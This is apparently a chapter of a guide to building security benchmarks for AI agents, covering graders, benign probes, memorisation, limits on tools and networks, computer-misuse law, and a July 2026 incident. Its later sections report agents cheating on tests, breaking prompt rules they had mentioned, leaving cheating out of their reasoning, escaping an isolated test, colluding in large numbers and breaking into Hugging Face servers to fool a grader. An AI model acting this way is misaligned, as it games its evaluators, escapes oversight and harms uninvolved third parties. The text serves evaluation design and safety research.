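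If the task is to repair the extractor, the grader needs the same two checks as for the photo viewer. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, a test of finding and repairing flaws, write the two checks as a product:

$$R = S \times F$$

For the extractor, $S$ is 1 if no hostile archive produces a marker, and $F$ is 1 if ordinary archives still unpack correctly. A patch passes only if both are 1. The hostile archives should point to the neighbouring folder in several ways, because a patch might block only the reference exploit. The ordinary archives should include subfolders and unusual but legitimate names, because a crude patch might reject those too.

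Other people's attacks are a good source of such variety. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between automatic systems that find and patch flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the final the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs of vulnerability. The organisers also assessed the patches by hand after the contest, according to the winning team in *ATLANTIS* (2025).

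Before any agent sees the extractor, the researchers run these controls:

| Control | Correct result | What a wrong result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Empty submission | No marker, and no credit | A marker remains from an earlier run, or the grader passes everything |
| Reference exploit on the vulnerable build | The marker appears | The exploit can't reach the flaw, or the grader looks in the wrong place |
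| Reference exploit on the patched build | No marker | The reference patch is incomplete |
| Ordinary archive on the patched build | Every file arrives in the permitted folder | The reference patch damages the program |
| Deliberately broken build that extracts nothing, submitted as a patch | The grader rejects it | The grader mistakes a dead program for a safe one |

A grader that only looked for markers would give the broken build full credit, because no hostile archive can produce a marker on it.

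### Benign probes

The marker file is a *benign probe*. It shows that a security rule has failed without doing anything an attacker would want. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, used three kinds of benign probe to test patches in agent frameworks, the software libraries with which developers build agents:

- a marker file outside the folder that should confine a file tool;
- a flag in memory that records whether the framework ran a harmless function it should have refused to run;
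- a check of whether an expression could reach a dangerous built-in function of the Python language, without calling that function.

To test a patch, Garware replayed the original exploit and also looked for a second route to the same forbidden action. In version 4.6.31 of the PraisonAI framework, the original exploit no longer worked, but a second route did. The next release, 4.6.32, closed that route, which the public catalogue of vulnerabilities now lists as a bypass of the earlier patch. Garware also compared versions from before and after five other patches, and in each case the probe worked only on the older version.

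Each probe runs alongside a positive control, an authorised action that should succeed. If the control fails, the verdict is "inconclusive". If it succeeds, the verdict is "violation" when the probe has its effect and "no violation observed" when it doesn't. The control has the same purpose as the broken extractor, because without it a framework that rejected every request would look secure. Garware ran the test through fourteen scenarios, twelve of them with deliberate faults such as a failed control or a leftover marker, and all fourteen gave the expected verdict. In an extra trial on another framework, an old marker with a fixed name produced a false "violation", which shows why the random token matters.

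A benign probe can prove less than a full attack. For PraisonAI, Garware put a harmless file in place and called the framework's loading functions directly. This showed that the rule failed, but not that an outsider could have reached those functions. Researchers can narrow this gap without a harmful payload. For two flaws in another framework, Garware sent the input through the normal message handling and got the same verdicts.

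Garware did not build a probe for another PraisonAI flaw that had no patch. Even a benign probe shows how to reach a flaw, and someone else could add the harmful part. Garware offers the test code only on request, and nobody else has reproduced the results.

### Four kinds of target

| Target | Safety of publishing it | Realism | Risk of memorised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects in real programs | High, because the flaw exists only in the researchers' copy | Real code with an artificial flaw | Low until the answers are public |
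| Deliberately vulnerable training applications | High, because nobody depends on the program | Low, because the programs are small and built around their flaws | High for well-known ones with published solutions |
| Old patched flaws | Medium, because exploits still work on machines without the patch | High | High, because reports and patches are public |
| Current software | Low, because a success may be a zero-day | Highest | Lowest, but there is no answer key |

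In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems searched real open-source programs for 63 planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on historical flaws, so that the language models could not recall the answers. The systems found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Such scores depend on the accuracy of the organisers' records. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, and correcting the figure to 63 raised the share found from 77% to 86%.

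Planting flaws also lets researchers publish a lot. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues put new flaws into real programs and released 100 tasks with their graders, reference patches and 4,400 recorded runs. They kept another 150 tasks private. The eleven agents they tested scored about the same on both sets, with a mean gap of 2.7 percentage points. If later agents do much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, memorisation will be a likely reason. But outsiders can't check the private tasks, which make up 60% of the benchmark, for mistakes.

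Training applications are small programs written to be attacked, often for teaching. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, built 20 such targets, ten web services and ten compiled programs with one main flaw in each, to compare five ways of organising agents under identical conditions. Using simple targets kept the cost low, at $40.88 in model fees for the 600 main runs. They concede that their benchmark is less realistic than BountyBench. It can show that one arrangement of agents beats another on the same tasks, but its success rates are weak evidence of how agents would perform on large programs.

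CyberGym uses 1,507 old, patched flaws from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. OSS-Fuzz saves the input that triggered each crash and keeps testing until the crash stops. The CyberGym team then searched the last day's changes for the one that fixed it. This gave them a vulnerable version, a patched version and a proof of vulnerability for each flaw. Each patch had to be at least three months old, which reduces the danger to users. It does not reduce the risk that a model has memorised the flaw, because older flaws have had more time to enter its training data.

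Testing agents on current software avoids that problem because nobody has published the flaws they are asked to find. The CyberGym team copied the latest versions of 431 projects to its own machines and told agents to look for any flaw. The agent using GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, which the researchers checked by hand, confirming 22 distinct zero-days. But without a list of all the flaws in those projects, they couldn't say what share the agent had missed. They also had to withhold the inputs that caused the crashes while the maintainers wrote patches.

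### Memorised answers

The CyberGym team tested for memorisation by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the later ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but the drop was not statistically significant, and two other models also showed no significant change. These results are weak evidence that memory doesn't matter, because GPT-4.1 was tested on only 142 later flaws and solved eight, so chance could hide a large effect. The models also solved few tasks of any age. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the perfect score of GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, on ExploitBench, whose tasks were old.

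In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in October by hiding the name of the software. They used business-logic flaws, in which every operation is legitimate but the program lets the wrong person perform it. In one log-management application, an ordinary user could create an access token belonging to an administrator. Such flaws don't crash the program, and its response looks the same as for a permitted request.

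They began with 154 flaws that became public between January 2025 and March 2026, and could rebuild 132 of them. For each one they:

- wrote down who must be able to do what to which data for the attack to count;
- built a container with the vulnerable program and any services it needed, such as a database;
- replaced product names, version numbers, telling web addresses and other clues, but kept the roles, permissions and workflows;
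- ran ordinary tasks in the program to find clues that appeared only while it was running;
- replayed a reference exploit, which had to work on the disguised program and fail on its patched twin.

A hidden grader checks for the forbidden effect, such as a change in stored data or private information reaching the wrong user, and must ignore permitted uses of the same function. The agent's own report would be a poor substitute, since one model submitted a proof that reported a confirmed vulnerability even when the responses looked like failures.

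Six agents tried all 132 tasks, once with only the running program and once with its source code as well. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11% of its attempts, and every agent failed on 69 of the flaws. GPT-6 Astra has no score, because OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 of its attempts in a follow-up test. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest models.

To measure the effect of the disguise, Yang and colleagues restored the product names and versions for 20 of the flaws, without revealing which flaw to look for. The six agents and two levels of access gave 240 attempts in each condition:

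| Condition | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 51 of 240 | 21.25% |
| Product identified | 98 of 240 | 40.83% |

Knowing the product turned 64 failures into successes and 17 successes into failures. Each attempt ran only once, so chance would produce some changes in both directions, but it would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided split. For a file-sharing program called Copyparty, successes rose from 2 of 12 to 12 of 12. For Gitea, which hosts source code, the name misled one agent, which remembered several old Gitea flaws and spent its whole run looking for them.

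Not all of the extra successes came from memorised answers. In the Copyparty case, one agent recalled a feature of the product rather than the flaw. With the names restored, 31.3% of the runs drew on prior knowledge of the software, and 24.2% drew on knowledge of vulnerabilities. The disguised score is the better guide to how an agent would do on unfamiliar software. Real attackers usually know the target's name, so the score with names restored is closer to the danger for a well-known product with an old flaw. The 20 flaws were a hand-picked mixture of easy and hard cases, so the doubling may not hold for all 132.

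### Are planted defects too easy?

Researchers often object that planted flaws are unlike real ones and easier to find. A planted flaw may stand out because it doesn't fit the way the programmer was thinking, as a real mistake would. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark with several planted flaws in each piece of code, acknowledges that planting can leave traces such as a sudden change of style. A model could learn to spot those traces without understanding the flaw. The benchmark also counts a correct report of a bug that was already in the code as a false alarm, which can make a good agent look worse.

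The most direct evidence for the objection comes from *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested how well twelve models found two kinds of bug in the same chip designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which language models had made while writing the designs, but only 9 of 504 bugs planted by changing a single operation in correct code. A changed operation may be easier to see than a mistake in code that reads naturally. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but these were design errors in chips, and the models missed fewer than 6% of either kind. A planted security flaw can also be much subtler than a single changed operation.

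Garg, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, found the opposite when they asked 14 older models to patch 15 real flaws in Java programs and 41 artificial variants of them. The models repaired the real flaws more often. Every artificial variant had to fail the same tests in the same way as the original, and only about 4% of the candidates did. The models may have seen the public patches for the real flaws. The uneven sample could also explain the result, because four of the real flaws supplied 28 of the 41 variants. If those four were hard to repair, they would have lowered the success rate on the artificial variants.

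Current results also suggest that planted defects are not necessarily easy. The best agent on CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5, repaired 67% of them per attempt, and 20 of the 250 were not repaired by any agent. Skill with planted defects carries over at least partly to other software. One model that Pahwa and colleagues trained on planted defects located 23 of 172 publicly reported flaws in programs it had not trained on, up from 7 before training.

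The objection is strongest when researchers use a score on planted defects to estimate how many flaws an agent would find in ordinary software. It matters less when they compare two agents on the same defects, although an agent that is good at noticing clumsy planting could still have an unfair advantage. Researchers can reduce both problems by modelling the defects on historical flaws, as DARPA's organisers did, and by testing the same agents on some recent real flaws. If the two tests rank the agents differently, the score on planted defects is probably not measuring the ability to find real flaws.

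### Why a local target does not make the agent harmless

A container limits what an agent can damage during the experiment, but a published harness also works on other programs. CyberGym showed this when it moved from testing agents on old flaws to testing them on the latest versions of 431 projects. It kept the same general-purpose harness and left out the description of the flaw.

The AI Cyber Challenge produced similar evidence. Its systems were competing to find planted defects, but they also found 18 real flaws, and every team found at least one. DARPA wanted defenders to have the systems, so it released four of the seven on the day it announced the results and said the others would follow. At an average cost of about $152 per task, both small software projects and criminals could afford to use them.

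Training an attacker on planted defects raises the same problem. Pahwa and colleagues call their defects "measurement instruments". Their attacking models learned only to hide a given flaw inside a useful code change and were not allowed to search for new weaknesses. During training, the share of the models' flawed changes that got past the original reviewers rose from 19% to 37%. Someone who wanted to slip a flaw into an open-source project could use that skill, even though the models had practised only on the researchers' copies.

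A test program can also be risky if its flaw is real. Yang and colleagues release a reference exploit for each of their 132 flaws, for use in the isolated containers. All the flaws have public fixes, but some installations will not have them, and the disguise may only slow down someone trying to work out which product an exploit fits. If researchers plant the defects themselves, they can publish the target, the exploit and the patch at little risk, and decide separately whether to release the agent.

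## Limits on the agent's tools, network and information

A test on the researchers' own machines can still give a misleading result if the agent finds the answer instead of working it out. An agent asked to repair the archive extractor could search the web for the official patch or look it up in the project's version history. Researchers therefore limit what the agent can do and see. Some of these limits also make the test safer, since an agent with no internet connection can't attack anything online.

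### Three kinds of limit

*Tool limits* control which actions the agent can take, such as reading files or running commands. *Network limits* control which machines it can reach. *Information limits* control what outside information about the flaw the agent can see, such as its CVE number (its identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), the official patch, the version history and web pages.

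For repairing the extractor, the scope might look like this:

| | Allowed | Denied | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read and edit the source code, build the extractor, run its ordinary tests | Use administrator rights, open the grader's folder | Every command and its output |
| Network | Connect to the service that runs the language model | Connect to any other address | Every attempted connection, including blocked ones |
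| Information | A description of the flaw, the vulnerable source code | The CVE number, official patch, later versions, version history and hidden tests | Every file the agent opens |

A gap in one limit can make another ineffective. If the agent has a command line, removing its web search tool doesn't cut it off from the web, because ordinary commands can also download pages. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, once allowed internet access during a coding test so that agents could install software packages. OpenAI's o3 used it to download newer versions of the programs it was supposed to repair, which already contained the fixes. Agents also found one Cybench answer without any search, in a configuration file that accidentally exposed it.

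### Asking and enforcing

A researcher can write "do not search the web" in the prompt or have the operating system block the connection. The block works even if the model ignores the prompt, as long as the researchers set it up correctly and close the other routes. *Recall not reasoning*, from the software-security company Endor Labs, describes a test whose prompt banned using web searches or version history to recover an existing patch. The agents instead read a repaired copy of the code that was already in their workspace.

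Some rules are hard to enforce with software. In one of CAISI's tests, agents had to take a server down by exploiting a particular flaw, but one agent flooded it with data instead. A network block would have stopped both attacks, because they used the same permitted connection. CAISI added a rule to the prompt that taking the server down by any other method would count as failure. Software also can't stop a model from using what it learned in training.

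Researchers can still check afterwards whether the agent followed the prompt. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that they review traces, themselves or with a language model, and mark runs in which the agent broke a rule as failures. This makes the score more accurate but comes too late to prevent any damage.

### Patch2Vuln

In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether an agent could work out what a security update had fixed by comparing only the compiled programs from before and after it. They used 25 pairs of Ubuntu Linux packages, 20 with a security fix and 5 without one as controls.

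The harness unpacks both versions, finds the functions that changed and ranks them by how much they look like security fixes. It gives the model, GPT-5.5, a file of evidence on each of the top-ranked ones. The model writes a first report and chooses tests, such as opening a malformed archive, from a short list. The harness creates the test files, runs both versions of the program on them in a container, and returns the results for a final report.

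The harness enforces the limit on tests, because the model never runs a command itself. It also withholds the security notices, the source code of the patches and the correct answers. Other rules exist only in the prompt. The model must not write attack instructions, and it must not rely on its memory of known flaws unless the compiled code supports the conclusion. The model could see the package names, however, so it may have recognised some of the flaws. David and Gervais leave a test with disguised names for future work.

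The agent identified a function changed by the security fix in 10 of the 20 updates and gave an acceptable general cause, such as an integer overflow, in 11. It did not falsely report a vulnerability in any of the five controls, although three contained real code changes. In seven of the ten failures, the harness never showed the model the right code. The score therefore depends on the harness and the information limit as well as the model's skill.

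The tests caused no crashes and revealed a difference between old and new behaviour in only two updates, both of tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic. For the XML library Expat, the agent found the right function and cause, but 41 tests showed no difference. The flaw may need larger inputs than the permitted tests could produce. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the same model could write an exploit if it had a command line and permission to try. The limits did keep exploits out of the published results.

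### How well prompt instructions work

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how far a prompt can stop agents from looking up answers. They gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, many of which have published solutions, and left web search on. Each model tried every challenge once under each of three prompts:

- no rule about cheating;
- a plain instruction to exploit the actual flaw and not look for the answer online or in the test environment;
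- a warning that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every trace, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded one model's results under the plain instruction because it had barely attempted the tasks.

| Prompt | Challenges passed | Passed without cheating | Attempts that involved cheating |
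|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Plain instruction | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Warning | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

Agents disobeyed instructions in the lower two rows, but "cheating" is a harsh word for the top row, where agents that searched for a solution used a tool they had been given and broke no stated rule. The top row mainly shows how easily answers leak when researchers set no limits.

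More agents solved challenges honestly when the prompt told them to. With no rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, 11 of them by cheating. With the plain instruction, it passed 20 without cheating, so it could evidently solve most of the challenges whose answers it had looked up. Counting cheated passes therefore overstates what a model can do, but excluding them can understate it.

With the warning, Opus 4.8 passed 14 challenges, a drop of six. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can move a model's result by about four challenges, so the warning may have discouraged legitimate work. But one drop of this size among 22 models is weak evidence.

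The warning cut the number of attempts involving web searches from 161 to 25, but the number in which agents looked for answers in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. That increase is small, though seven models that hadn't done this without a rule did it under the warning. In seven attempts, the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it. Eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that researchers should use such prompts, which take almost no effort to add, but still need enforced limits.

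AISI also found rule-breaking in its own hacking tests, which state what is out of bounds. All five models it examined tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

Asking an agent is a poor way to find out whether it cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, when questioned, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated. Logs need to record the agent's commands and connections because its own account may leave out the cheating.

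### Nine factors that change a score

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, studied how much patching scores depend on the way researchers set up the test. They collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust. They ran controlled experiments on some factors and illustrated others with individual runs that went wrong.

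| Factor | What they found |
|---|---|
| Build and test instructions in the prompt | With instructions, the share of C/C++ patches that stopped the crash rose from 72% to 92%. Go and Rust changed by about four points or less |
| Internet access | One agent downloaded the official patch and followed its approach |
| File permissions | One agent opened the grader's folder and reproduced the official patch |
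| Time limits and hidden behaviour of the harness | Each command stalled for about two minutes |
| Tests written by the agent | One agent's tests clashed with the grader's, so a correct patch counted as a failure |
| Definition of success | 90.2% of Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash, but only 60.7% passed the maintainers' own tests |
| Form of the proof of vulnerability | A readable program raised the Go score from 69.4% to 95.2%. An opaque data file left the C/C++ score at 92% |
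| Origin of the source code | One agent found a nearly identical earlier fix in the version history |
| Mix of programming languages | Build instructions mattered most in C/C++, and a readable proof of vulnerability made a large difference in Go |

The 20-point rise in C/C++ comes from only five of 25 bugs, and each condition ran once. The explanation is still plausible. Go and Rust projects mostly use their language's standard build commands, while C/C++ projects each have their own, so an agent without instructions may be unable to test its patch. The experiment on proofs of vulnerability is harder to interpret because the two groups used different languages and the C/C++ agents already had a crash report that showed where the fault was.

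The results also depended heavily on how success was defined. One bug made PHP, a language for building websites, crash when a program asked for a range of values with incompatible endpoints. A patch could stop the crash by rejecting every mixture of numbers and text, but PHP is supposed to accept some mixtures. That patch would pass the crash test and PHP's existing tests but fail the new test that PHP's developers wrote along with their own fix. About a third of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash failed a test of this kind.

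A network limit can lower a score by accident. The coding tool Claude Code asked a second, smaller model to check each command, but the researchers' server had no route to that model, so each request stalled for two minutes before timing out. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have blamed the main model for being slow.

Le and colleagues then examined the designs of 13 benchmarks and datasets, including five that researchers use with agents. SWE-bench and MultiSWE-bench test general bug-fixing, and Agentless is a repair system that follows a fixed procedure. SEC-bench and PatchAgent deal with security flaws.

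| Benchmark | Files and tools | Internet | Version history | Time limit documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Depends on the agent's harness | Depends on the agent's harness | Removed thoroughly only for Python tasks | Yes |
| MultiSWE-bench | Depends on the agent's harness | Depends on the agent's harness | Fully available | No |
| Agentless | Fixed procedure with no command line | No web tool, but no network block | Partly removed | Yes |
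| SEC-bench | Partly restricted | Open | Fully available | No |
| PatchAgent | Three tools with no command line | No web tool, but no network block | Still in the copy the agent reads | Yes |

None of the five benchmarks covers all nine factors, and none blocks the internet at the network level. SEC-bench counts a patch as a success if the known crash stops. SWE-bench, MultiSWE-bench and PatchAgent don't fully protect the grader's tests from the agent's changes. SEC-bench and MultiSWE-bench don't document what the agent is told about building the program. Every benchmark except MultiSWE-bench covers a single language or language family.

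Le and colleagues did not rerun these benchmarks, so the table shows where answers could leak but not how many scores are wrong. A careful team could also add its own limits when running the benchmarks. Le and colleagues used ordinary tools to set such limits in their own harness. The agent's container can reach only the model service, and the agent has no administrator rights and gets a single snapshot of the vulnerable code instead of the version history.

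### Letting the agent search, but hiding the answers

Some tasks are unrealistic without web access. When a company learns of a flaw in a library, it needs to know whether its own program is affected, and an analyst would start by reading about the flaw. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien et al., 2026) therefore gives agents the CVE number and lets them search the web. In each of its 75 cases, drawn from 35 real projects, the agent decides whether the project is affected and, if not, why. For example, the project may include the library but never call the faulty function.

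Shi and colleagues removed the version history and kept the answers out of the agent's container. A web search couldn't find the answers either, because five annotators had worked them out by hand and nobody had published them. To check for leaks, the researchers read the 75 public discussions from which they had drawn the cases. Only three addressed whether the flaw was exploitable, and none contained the annotators' labels. The researchers also asked two models to complete passages from 19 of these discussions. One of the 38 attempts matched the original, and only because the text repeated a title in the prompt.

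GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether the project was affected in 89.3% of cases, and gave both the right verdict and the right reason in 78.2%. The lower figure is more informative, because an agent that always answered "not affected" would get the verdict right 70.7% of the time.

This protection may not last. Shi and colleagues say they intend to include the labels in the released data, so a later agent with web access might find them. Researchers could block the pages that host the labels, but a future model might still have learned them in training.

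### Scope that is too tight or too loose

Tight limits on an agent can make a test understate what an attacker could do. Real attackers search the web, install software and read official patches. CAISI saw agents use the internet legitimately to consult documentation and, for code-breaking challenges, to look up the factors of large numbers. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026), which compared ten models on 200 hacking challenges, found that success depended mainly on the tools in the environment and the choice of model. An agent with few tools might therefore fail at an attack that the same model could carry out on an ordinary laptop.

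For this reason, AISI deliberately left internet access on in a July 2026 test, and an agent acted against outside systems during the test. As a compromise, CAISI keeps its agents offline in coding tests but lets them install packages and visit a list of approved sites in hacking tests. It also relaxed a prompt rule that had forbidden agents to look up any further details of a flaw. They may now download the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but not a published analysis or exploit.

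The right limits depend on what the researchers want to show. To test whether an agent can repair a flaw that nobody has fixed, they must not let it see the official patch. To measure the danger the agent poses to computers that haven't installed the patch, they should let it see the patch, because real attackers can. ExploitBench gives its agents the patch for every flaw, so its scores apply to computers that haven't installed the patch.

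Where possible, researchers can run the same tasks with and without the extra information to measure its effect, as Yang and colleagues did with product names. This costs more, and running the less restricted version safely requires stronger protection for other people's systems.

### What a paper needs to say about scope

Le and colleagues propose a short checklist for patching benchmarks: the exact prompts, the tools and network access, the origin and cleaning of the source code, the definition of success, and an analysis of the failures. Together with the evidence on cheating, it suggests that a paper should state:

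- the full prompt, including any rules, build instructions or proof of vulnerability;
- every tool, the agent's file permissions, and the time and turn limits;
- the addresses the agent could reach, and whether software blocked the rest or the prompt only forbade them;
- the version of the source code, what history remained, and whether the agent knew the product name or CVE number;
- how the grader defined success;
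- how the researchers looked for rule-breaking, how often they found it, and the score with and without the affected runs.

Most of this information is safe to publish even when the exploits and traces are not, because it describes the test conditions rather than how to attack anything. The exceptions are any prompt that contains a dangerous proof of vulnerability and the name of any product with an unpatched flaw. Researchers can describe both in general terms.

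A few sentences would be enough to describe these limits for the extractor. The agent had a command line without administrator rights, and the operating system blocked every connection except the one to the model. The source code had no version history. The prompt included a description of the flaw without its CVE number and a request not to use any patch the agent remembered. A reader would then know that the agent couldn't have downloaded the official patch, but might have recalled it from training.

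## Keeping other people's systems out of the experiment

Limits on an agent's network connection also protect people who have nothing to do with the test. Researchers who build attack agents share a basic rule that an agent may attack a computer only with its owner's consent. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and at AISI broke this rule, although nobody had told them to attack outsiders.

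### Consent and harm to bystanders

A penetration tester normally works under a written agreement that names the systems to attack, the permitted methods and the dates. The owner can then make backups, warn staff and stop the test if something goes wrong. Many companies also publish a standing invitation for outside researchers to test their systems, with similar limits. A company that an agent attacks by accident has no chance to prepare.

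The victim also can't tell that the attack is an experiment. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also advised its users to replace their access tokens. So even an intrusion that destroys nothing can create a lot of work for the victim. If the target is a software project, the harm can spread to everyone who installs the program.

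### Computer-misuse law

Access without permission can also be a crime. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information from it. Victims can sometimes sue too. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits, and the department can withdraw it.

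Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for research, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, was still only proposing one. The Act also affects publication, because section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for this kind of crime.

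In the EU, a 2013 directive requires member states to punish intentional access to computer systems "without right", at least if the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive, encourages but does not require governments to protect researchers from prosecution. Since 2023, Belgium has protected researchers who report a flaw promptly, do no more than they need to prove it and intend no harm. Portugal added a similar exemption in December 2025. An agent that accesses servers in several countries could therefore create different legal risks in each.

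These protections fit AI experiments poorly because they cover people who look for a flaw in somebody's system so that the owner can fix it. Researchers who test an agent want to learn about the agent, and if it enters an outside system, their better defence is probably that they did not intend the access. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who said after the Hugging Face incident that breaking the law requires that "you knowingly hack a website". Hutchins is not a lawyer, and he also called the law on AI-enabled hacking unclear. The defence may become harder to use, especially against a claim of negligence, now that several laboratories have published accounts of agents attacking other people's systems.

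New US state AI laws do little to protect security researchers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for these researchers, examined ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). By August, four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. All ten regulate large AI developers. None creates a new offence for researchers, but none contains a *safe harbour*, a rule that would stop developers from treating authorised, good-faith research as misuse.

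Disclose.io expects the bills to affect researchers indirectly. Two bills that have not become law, one in Michigan and one in Illinois, would have developers plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. A larger group, which includes all four new laws, covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That definition excludes a test that a person directs, but it might include an authorised test that an agent runs alone. A developer with either duty has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like an attack, and usually no reason to check whether the user has permission. Most of the bills concern disasters with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No authorised test comes close, but developers have to filter requests by what the model might be able to do. Disclose.io calls this an inference and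 acknowledges that AI companies refused such requests before the bills existed.

Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds what was authorised. Developers therefore do not have to plan for authorised tests as a risk, although they can still refuse to help with them.

### Substitutes for live systems

Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent could take over accounts on a photo-sharing website. They can avoid the legal problem and the risk to real users by building every part of the site themselves.

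| Live system | Substitute | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| The website | A *self-hosted copy*: the same software on the researchers' machines | The company's own settings, and staff who might notice an attack |
| Email, payment and login services | *Simulated services* that give realistic replies but pass nothing on | Any behaviour the researchers didn't think to imitate |
| The users | *Synthetic accounts* with invented names, photographs and passwords | People who fall for a trick or become suspicious |
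| Software downloads | A fixed collection of packages, copied in advance | Any tool that is missing from the collection |

An email address that a researcher invents may belong to a real person. Internet standards reserve some domain names, such as example.com and any name ending in .test, for examples and experiments. Synthetic accounts should use one of these names so that a message sent outside the laboratory by mistake doesn't reach anyone.

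Researchers can host their own copy of a product only if they can get the software. For a closed product, they need the vendor's help or a simulation, which may lack the original's flaws. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that after the recent containment failures, safe tests should not reproduce sensitive networks perfectly, and that evaluators should state the limits of their results. It also asks Congress to fund secure cyber ranges, which would help university groups that can't afford to build a realistic network.

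### Why a consenting site is not enough

Some websites are set up for anyone to practise attacking, so a researcher who sends an agent to one has the owner's consent. But the agent needs access to the public internet to reach the site, and it may end up on someone else's system by mistyping an address, following a link or looking elsewhere for the answer. The practice site may also run on rented servers whose owner has not agreed to the test.

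During OpenAI's July test, an agent took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it to attack Hugging Face. Modal's own platform was unaffected. The customer had not agreed to the test, and could not have consented on Hugging Face's behalf anyway.

Happe and Cito recommend that researchers consult an ethics board whenever an agent reaches its target over the public internet, even with the target's consent. In their audit, nine papers reported no ethics review but might have needed one. Four of these had sent agents over the internet to a system built for such tests, and they counted these four because an accident could affect unrelated people.

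An ethics board that usually reviews research on human participants may know little about networks, but it could still ask who would be affected if the agent reached systems outside the experiment, and who would notice.

### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working exploit. The models ran without the safeguards of the public products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment, without direct internet access. The agent could install software only through a service on OpenAI's machines.

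The agents got out of the test environment and looked for information that would help them pass. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's first public statement, as updated on 28 July, adds that agents used other people's accounts on four more services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

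METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not be exploited. Their goal was to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They expected it to check their method as well as their answer, but OpenAI's version did not check the method.

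OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Researchers can avoid impossible tasks by requiring a working reference exploit for every task, as in the archive-extractor example, but the test then can't include flaws that no one has yet exploited.

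OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission during training. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the internal software service. It made repairs and resumed testing two days later.

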